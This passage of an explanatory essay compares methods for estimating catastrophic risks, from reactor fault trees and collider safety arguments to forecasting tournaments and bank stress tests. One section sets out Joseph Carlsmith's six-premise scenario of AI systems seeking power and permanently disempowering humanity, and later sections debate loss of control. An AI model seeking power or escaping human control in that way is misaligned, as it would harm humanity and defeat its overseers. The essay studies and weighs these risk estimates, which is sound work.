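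A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. The gates stay shut if they jam, if the operator makes a mistake, or if the power fails. The power fails only if both the public grid and the standby generator fail. Where one cause is enough, the engineers add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small, and where several causes must occur together they multiply. Suppose that during such a flood the chance of a jam is 0.01, of a mistake 0.005, of a grid failure 0.1 and of a generator failure 0.05. Then:

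$$P(\text{gates stay shut}) = 0.01 + 0.005 + (0.1 \times 0.05) = 0.02$$

$$P(\text{overtopping}) = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$$

This is the figure in the table, and the engineers have reached it without a single case of overtopping to count.

The multiplication in the first line is valid only if the grid and the generator fail independently. If the storm that brings down the power lines also floods the generator half the time, the chance of losing both is 0.05 instead of 0.005, and the chance of overtopping more than triples, to 0.00325. Engineers call it a common mode failure when one cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up.

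### The Reactor Safety Study

In March 1972, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an adviser to the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission wanted to know how likely a major reactor accident was and what its consequences would be. Rasmussen proposed adding up the probabilities of the many chains of component failures that could lead to one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project in January 1975 and published its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) that October.

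By then, American commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without any fuel melting. That record, like a century without a dam failure, was little help in estimating how likely a rare accident was.

An official study in 1957 estimated an upper limit on the harm from an accident, to help Congress decide how much of the damage the government should cover, but gave little attention to probability. Rasmussen's team complained that many people had misunderstood the results of such early studies, and this may be an early case of readers mistaking a conditional loss for a risk. But some officials at the team's original sponsor wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to the agency's history of the project, *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011).

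Conventional safety analysis required enough backup equipment to keep the safety systems working, and did not consider their total failure. An appendix to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* explains that the team instead treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability. The team had planned to rely on fault trees, but these were poorly suited to accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. So the analysts used event trees to define thousands of accident paths, and fault trees to estimate how likely each system on a path was to fail. Nuclear plants had too short a record to supply most of the failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts, so the team drew on industries such as chemical processing and fossil-fuel power. The team then calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

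The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980. It concluded that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. For a single plant, it gave these annual chances for the rest of the curve:

| Deaths soon after the accident | Annual chance per plant |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
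| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest value reported) | about 1 in a billion |

The team estimated that, with 100 nuclear plants, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite that killed 1,000 people in an American city. These figures exclude later deaths from cancer, which the team estimated separately.

There was some evidence that the method worked. Earlier calculations of the reliability of engineered systems had given failure rates far below those seen in practice, largely because analysts had treated failures as independent. Rasmussen's team searched for common mode failures throughout, and where measured failure rates for whole systems were available, its estimates closely matched them. This is good evidence for the estimates of system failures but weaker evidence for the chance of 3,300 deaths, which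 depends on a long chain of further assumptions. An argument that an event has a one-in-a-billion chance is also more likely than one in a billion to contain a mistake.

The team acknowledged much of this in the body of the study. It gave most component failure rates an uncertainty of a factor of 10 or 100, and called common mode failure the most uncertain part of the work. It left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate how likely an attempt was. Readers of the curves might not have noticed that they covered only accidents. According to the NRC history, the executive summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the limited data justified. An outside committee that reviewed the study in 1977 and 1978 praised its methodology, and Kaplan and Garrick write that the committee's main criticism concerned the uncertainty of the curves. The general approach,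 now called probabilistic risk assessment, plays a major role in how the NRC regulates reactors.

### What numbers add to a decision

One argument for stating probabilities is that planners cannot avoid acting on them. Suppose the city could make the dam earthquake-proof for $1 million a year, and that it values preventing a death at $10 million. A breach that kills 10,000 people would then cost $100 billion, and the work is worth the money if the annual chance of a breach is above

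$$\frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$100{,}000\text{ million}} = 0.00001$$

If the council refuses to pay, it is acting as if the chance is below 1 in 100,000, whether or not anyone has mentioned a probability. It may not believe the chance is that low, because it may have no money or may want to spend it on a hospital. At most, a refusal shows that the council puts the chance below the threshold, not how far below. The threshold is still useful, because the seismologists may find it easier to say whether the chance is above or below 1 in 100,000 than to say exactly what it is.

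Giving probabilities also reveals hidden disagreements. Two officials can agree that a breach is "unlikely" when one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Once they have given figures, they can ask what evidence would change their estimates. Suppose one seismologist thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the fault can still move and another thinks 80 percent. They agree that a certain soil pattern would be ten times as likely if the fault can move as if it can't. If a trench reveals the pattern, the first should move to about 9 percent and the second to about 98 percent. They still disagree, but the city now knows which observation would raise both estimates. For a policymaker, such warning signs may matter more than either seismologist's exact figure.

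Kaplan and Garrick do this updating with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability using new evidence. Suppose engineers think the dam's gates fail either once in 100 years or once in 1,000, and find both rates equally credible. If the gates have worked for 50 years, the chance that the higher rate is right falls only from 50 to 39 percent. If the same type of gate has also failed 8 times in 1,000 years of service at other dams, the odds in favour of the higher rate then rise to about 8,000 to 1, provided that those gates really are comparable. Kaplan and Garrick also claim that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. This is more plausible for gates than for faults, because experts on faults start from different models and have little data to bring them into agreement.

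Probabilities also help the city set priorities. Under maximin, it would attend to the earthquake and ignore the gates. With the risk curve, it can compare the benefits of each repair. If new gates would cut the chance of gate failure by nine-tenths, they would save 0.09 lives a year on average, which the city can weigh against their cost. It need not rely on the average alone. Rasmussen's team observed that the public tolerates many small accidents more readily than one large accident with the same average toll, and a council that feels the same way can read the chance of a very large loss from the curve and give it extra weight. Kaplan and Garrick thought it a mistake to ask whether a risk is acceptable in itself. The city has to consider its alternatives, including whether the same money would save more lives if spent on safer roads or cleaner drinking water.

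Finally, people can score probabilities after the event. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave a 70 percent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. A lower average over many forecasts is better. But scoring works badly for rare catastrophes. If the dam survives the year, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both score almost zero, and centuries might pass before anyone could tell which was better. Analysts can instead score forecasts of the more common steps in a scenario, such as floods and generator failures. They can also see who does well on short-term questions, though that skill may not carry over to catastrophes.

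### Events without precedent

Fault trees work best when engineers know the parts of a system and have seen similar parts fail. For some catastrophes neither is true, and the analyst must rely on judgement alone. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, addressed such a case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems would seize power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy its long-term potential. He used a chain of conditional probabilities, dividing the scenario into six premises and giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

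| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
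| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation follows one path through an event tree. Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and calls it a lower bound, because AI systems could also take power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The figure is a lower bound only because it omits other paths, and the true chance could be below 5 percent if his probabilities for the premises are too high.

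The result also depends on how many premises the analyst chooses. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each additional premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never goes above 90 percent can give a three-premise argument a probability of at most 73 percent, and a twelve-premise argument at most 28 percent. People may also fail to fully assume the earlier premises when they judge a later one. By the fifth premise, they should be imagining a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. If they answer with today's world in mind, their estimate will probably be too low.

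Using fewer premises does not solve the problem, because a single premise can require several things to happen without listing them. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The agreement is weak evidence, since he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

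Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the answer ran from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10 percent. He argues that a rough number still communicates his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and makes it easier for others to disagree productively, though a sceptic could take the instability as proof that the number is worthless. The table supports his point about disagreement, since a reader who would change only the third premise, from 40 percent to 10 percent, can see that the total falls to about 1.3 percent.

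By December 2025, researchers were proposing to make such estimates a regular part of AI regulation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building traces the steps from a source of danger to an actual harm, and risk estimation gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. They argue that officials need estimates as well as scenarios to weigh one danger against another or against the benefits of a technology, and that analysts need the causal structure of scenarios to know which conditional probabilities to combine.

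Touzet and colleagues find that AI developers mostly do not fully estimate either the likelihood or the size of potential harms. Developers test what their models can do, but a capability is a source of risk, and a test score doesn't measure how likely or how large any harm would be. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that begins when a company releases a model able to write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or other access. The later branches cover whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. With a probability at each branch, a government could see where the model adds most to the danger and where a safeguard would help most. However, the branches are not independent. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so an analyst who gives every attempt the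 same chance of success will underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

The paper outlines a regulatory scheme in which developers would build these models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with risk limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues would combine this with fixed guarantees against the worst outcomes, as the nuclear and aviation industries do.

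Rasmussen's team could trace how the failure of one reactor part would affect the rest because engineers had designed every pump and valve. AI analysts have no comparable design to work from, since developers train models on data instead of assembling them from parts they understand. Historical data are also scarce, so many of the probabilities would have to come from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend using formal procedures to question these experts, training them to judge their own confidence, and revising the estimates as new evidence arrives. They do not claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones, and they warn that people tend to give figures too much weight, especially when the figures look precise.

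## The case that numbers for unprecedented catastrophes are unfounded

Experts asked for a probability will usually give one, whether or not they have a good basis for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody has a good basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compares such estimates to a claim that aliens have an 80 percent chance of landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would act on that figure without asking for the evidence. But people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement, even when the number is a guess, because most risk estimates they see come from a sound method, such as those insurers use.

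Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these figures in public policy, and are happy for academics to produce them and for companies to use them. A government has to justify its use of power to the people it burdens. Narayanan and Kapoor assume, as a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to release AI models for anyone to download, it must give a reason to those who would have benefited. A forecaster's belief that the risk is 10 percent is not a sufficient reason unless the forecaster can explain the figure. That explanation could rest on similar past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

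### Past cases and theories

An inductive estimate, one based on past cases, needs a reference class, a set of events similar enough to count together. A car insurer might use all drivers in the same city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinctions of other animals, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build an AI system far more capable than humans, or whether people would lose control of it. They accept that this case differs from car insurance in degree, as Knight did when he wrote about classes.

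Even plentiful data may not help if all of it comes from much smaller events. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal illustrates this with a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of deaths per attack follows a power law, which means that each time the death toll grows tenfold, the chance of an attack at least that deadly falls by a constant factor. By extending this trend to the whole human population, titotal got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years, and advised readers not to take the result very seriously. The trend held over three orders of magnitude, and titotal had extended it over seven more. If the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the answer could be 1,000 times lower. The exponent that sets its slope had also varied between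 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of more than 10 billion.

A deductive estimate comes from a theory of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids when combined with past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and because the system is purely physical, they can work out how often larger ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to destroy the world's agriculture. But as titotal points out, we can't use data to determine whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid.

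AI has no theory comparable to the asteroid models. Some researchers estimate how much computing a human-level system would need by assuming it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this method far more tenuous than the asteroid models, and it does not address loss of control.

An analyst without a theory can still divide an event into steps, as Carlsmith did, but then has to judge how the steps are related. In 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had to survive six stages, with a 50 percent chance at each, which gives 1.6 percent. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. One surprising result does not prove a 2 percent forecast wrong, but titotal suggests that Silver's likely mistake was using 50 percent for every stage, since a candidate strong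 enough to survive the early stages probably has a better than even chance at the later ones.

### Estimates from judgement

If neither past cases nor a theory will do, forecasters have only their judgement. The most elaborate attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

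| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper figure for the experts is at least 100 times the lower figure for the superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at the participants' reasons and found no quantitative models of what would happen after someone built a powerful AI system, only speculation that anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI system might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

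The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In a survey that titotal quotes, the institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, the institute gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. At least one of these answers must be wildly wrong. The result shows how little a number may mean when the person giving it has nothing to check it against, though it does not show that experts' estimates are equally unstable, since the respondents were members of the public.

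Misplaced modesty can also inflate an estimate. titotal imagines someone asking Ed, who knows almost nothing about volcanoes, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. His answer is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. Ed has treated his own ignorance as evidence that an eruption is fairly likely. The probability of extinction has no obvious lower limit, whereas someone guessing the population of Tanzania can at least rule out 20 billion.

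Forecasters can also be swayed by other people's guesses. If a prominent researcher puts a new danger at 5 percent, others may adjust only slightly from that figure until it becomes the moderate view. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects would push the average estimate up. Other biases can push it down, such as the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive, and they leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

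They also doubt that the numbers help officials. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. If this is right, a probability can create the illusion of quantifiability as easily as a loss figure can. But Khan's remark also supports Carlsmith's case for using numbers, because nobody would have known she meant 15 percent if she had said only that she was optimistic.

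### Track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past successes are not a good reason to trust an unexplained estimate for a very rare event. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they consider. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for an event with a one in a million chance. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

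These numbers are so large partly because luck affects the two sets of events differently. If both people forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1 percent. Someone could perhaps run such a test in a field with many rare events, such as insurance, but nobody could run it on extinctions.

There is some evidence on long-range forecasts of less extreme events. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and he could score all of the answers by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, report the results. The 13 forecasters in 1988 and the 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries,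 would become a declared nuclear power. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions. In each field, Tetlock compared specialists with well-educated people from other fields. These are the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the field | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
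| The overall rate of change, given to every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| No change anywhere | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Beating the overall rate of change was an achievement, because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9 percent to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Specialists had no advantage on borders. The nuclear results are evidence against the strongest sceptics, who had said that forecasting this far ahead was impossible.

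But Tetlock and colleagues had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and they warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from such small samples. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Changes happened in 12 percent of the nuclear cases and 23 percent of the border cases over 25 years, so they were not rare in the way that extinction is. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and to answer zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of all answers were zero, and forecasters could not distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in a million.

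The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5 percent for the next 10 years and 11 percent for the next 25, while the others gave 13 and 18 percent. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues accept that we cannot know whether the true annual risk was 5 percent or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war would be about 28 percent. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent, so their different records do not help us choose between them.

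The persuasion tournament has a similar problem. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists their subjects, including bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems' abilities). In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that superforecasters and experts had performed equally well overall. This gives us little reason to prefer the experts' 3 percent chance of extinction by AI to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse.

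Even a clear winner on the short-term questions would have settled little about extinction. Someone who correctly predicted AI test scores for 2024 might deserve more trust about how fast AI will improve, which is one part of the question. Those predictions would not show whether that person was right about people losing control of AI, or about whether humanity would survive if they did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, because these events are common enough to show who predicts them well.

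### The burden of proof

Governments have to make decisions even when nobody can give them a good probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts commonly have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgements. He thinks there is no alternative to using such estimates when doing nothing is one of the options.

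Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. They had no large statistical trials to support the warning. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. A sceptic could reply that the engineers who gave the warning knew much more about their seals than anyone knows about future AI systems. Price acknowledges that their expertise was unusually clear, since they had designed the part that failed.

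Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Price that one side should bear more of the burden of proof, but they disagree about which side. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's observation that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price treats a possible catastrophe like the heart attack. The worse it would be, the more improbable it must be before we can ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI more like a criminal conviction, and expect whoever wants to limit freedom to prove the case. Better forecasts might narrow this disagreement, but it is partly about which mistake is worse.

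Price's principle has a well-known difficulty, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, anyone could block a project by imagining such a disaster. Price replies that this is not relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those estimates unfounded. They worry that a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development, even though nobody has a method that supports the 1 percent figure.

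Narayanan and Kapoor's own position has a gap too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, a claim they planned to defend in a later essay. But if the estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be higher than forecasters think as well as lower. A reader who commented on the original essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their claim if nobody can estimate the risk. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that these policies should also help if it is high. Adding that requirement would bring their position close to RAND's robust decision making.

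In *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability* (2016), the historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller raises similar doubts about experts' assessments of distant catastrophes such as those from climate change. She suggests that decision makers rely on rules of thumb suited to the situation rather than wait for better numbers, and that they accept that both experts and the public have limited knowledge.

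### When the argument may be wrong

Very low estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Its theory might be wrong, its model might leave something out, or someone might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If $X$ means that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

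$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

$$P(X) = (10^{-9} \times 0.999) + (0.001 \times 0.001) \approx 10^{-6}$$

The answer is about one in a million, 1,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

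Both of the 0.1 percent figures are guesses, though there is some evidence for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In another study, about 11 percent of sampled statistical results from two leading journals contained errors, mostly slips in rounding and copying that would rarely overturn a safety argument. More serious mistakes happen even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

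The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the estimated risk would be only two in a billion. The formula therefore does not measure the danger any better than the report did, but it shows that anyone who claims a risk as low as one in a billion must also defend estimates of how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were.

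A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall, so allowing for mistakes will almost always raise it. The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. At the dam above the city, the planners put the annual chance of an earthquake breach at 1 in 100,000. If there is a 1 percent chance that both seismologists' models are wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a breach in that case, the correction roughly doubles the estimate. Adding the same amount to the 1 in 100 chance of a gate failure would make no practical difference.

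Some people have objected that the same reasoning could rule out dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is harmless can be completely certain. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can describe how a falling pencil would destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the argument to their own method, concluding that even if there is a 90 percent chance it is wrong, the one in a billion estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

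### The safety of a particle collider

In 1999 physicists faced a question of this kind about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of unusual matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. Two groups also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. They used the Moon's survival and the lack of any unusual loss of stars to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten-year run.

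The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that such an upper limit is not an estimate of the risk, which could be zero, as current theory predicts. But for the limit to be reassuring without relying on that theory, people have to be willing to accept a risk of that size. With a world population of about 6 billion, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population in this way.

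The physicists had also misinterpreted their own limits. The group with the 2 in 100 million figure wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years, but over that time its limit allows for one expected destruction of the Earth. In its first paper, the other group included a limit of about 1 in 10,000, on cautious assumptions, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, that group withdrew the reassurance and said it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable, though it still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the original paper, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

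Ord and colleagues also describe a subtler flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to ask if the Earth had been destroyed. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw and corrected it. Their new limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, far below the old one. The case supports the warning that experts can miss mistakes in safety arguments, but it also shows that a mistake doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

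Kent describes an earlier figure that seems to have had no basis. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. The surviving analysis contains no probability, only an argument that such a reaction could not reasonably be expected. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large.

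Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven suggested an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent objects that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one. He points to British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the annual chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. To be equally strict about killing everyone, a government would have to keep the chance below about one in a million billion per year. Kent acknowledges that this might be too strict given the benefits of research. He mainly recommends that society agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that experts with no stake in it help judge whether it meets them.

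## The case for rules and stress tests built on fixed scenarios

Some regulators set their limits in advance, as Kent recommended, by choosing a severe case and requiring institutions to analyse it or be able to withstand it. Suppose a government requires every dam above a city to be able to release a flood of 5,000 cubic metres a second. The government does not have to show that such a flood is likely or convince the dams' owners that it is. The owners' engineers only have to calculate whether the gates and the spillway can release that much water.

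Without such a rule, the owner of a weak dam could hire an expert who put the chance of the flood at one in a million, and the government could hardly prove the expert wrong. If owners could choose the flood, they would tend to choose one their dams could already survive. Testing every dam against the same flood also lets officials compare dams and repair the weakest first. The standard scenarios Farber recommends would save agencies from writing new ones each time and give researchers a common subject to study.

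Officials still have to explain why they chose 5,000 cubic metres and not 2,000 or 50,000, and their answer will depend partly on how likely they think such floods are. So the rule replaces many arguments about individual dams with one public argument about the standard. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify the burdens they impose applies to the standard too. Governments can meet that demand fairly easily for recessions, since American unemployment reached 10 percent in both 1982 and 2009, but it is much harder to meet for a catastrophe without precedent. The rule is also less demanding than maximin, because an owner whose dam can handle the flood is free to run it for profit.

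### The American bank stress test

A stress test calculates how an institution or system would fare in a severe scenario. The best-known example is the yearly test that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs on large American banks. The test focuses on capital, what a bank owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, and a bank whose capital runs out cannot repay everyone who lent it money.

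Michael Barr, now a governor of the Federal Reserve, was at the US Treasury when the bank stress tests began in 2009. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he recalls that investors could not tell which banks would survive the financial crisis and assumed the worst about all of them. The government tested 19 large banks against a recession deeper than forecasters expected and published each bank's result. Ten had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of them raised their share from private sources within six months. Barr thinks the test worked partly because public money was available to any bank that could not raise enough.

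Congress made the test permanent in 2010. It now covers banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), though the smaller of these groups generally take it every other year.

The Federal Reserve's staff first decide how far unemployment will rise in the scenario, then choose paths for national output, house prices, interest rates and other variables that fit the pattern of past recessions. Unemployment normally peaks at 10 percent or more, however low it was at the start, so the imagined downturn is steeper when the economy is doing well. The Federal Reserve designed it this way because borrowers look safest in good times. In the 2026 scenario, announced in February, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall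 by 39 percent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The staff then feed the scenario and detailed data from each bank into 21 models, which the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) divides into four groups. One group estimates losses on loans, using past relationships such as the one between unemployment and defaults. Another estimates losses on trading and securities. A third estimates the bank's income and running costs, and the last combines these estimates to calculate the bank's capital. The calculation covers nine quarters and assumes that the bank's balance sheet does not change, so a bank cannot pass by planning to stop lending in a recession.

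Banks with large trading businesses face a further shock to market prices. The staff count the resulting losses in the first quarter of the scenario because markets can collapse within days. Most of these banks must also assume that one trading partner goes bankrupt, the one whose failure would cost them the most.

Consider an invented bank with capital of $120 billion. Its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more than safe ones, are $1,000 billion. In the scenario it loses $70 billion on loans and $20 billion on trading, but earns $40 billion from its other business, so its net loss is $50 billion. Ignoring tax, its capital ratio before and after is

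$$\frac{120}{1000} = 12\%, \qquad \frac{120 - 50}{1000} = 7\%$$

If the ratio later recovered to 8 percent, the staff would still use the lowest point, 7 percent. They subtract it from the starting ratio and add the dividends that the bank plans to pay over four quarters, here $5 billion. The result is the bank's stress capital buffer:

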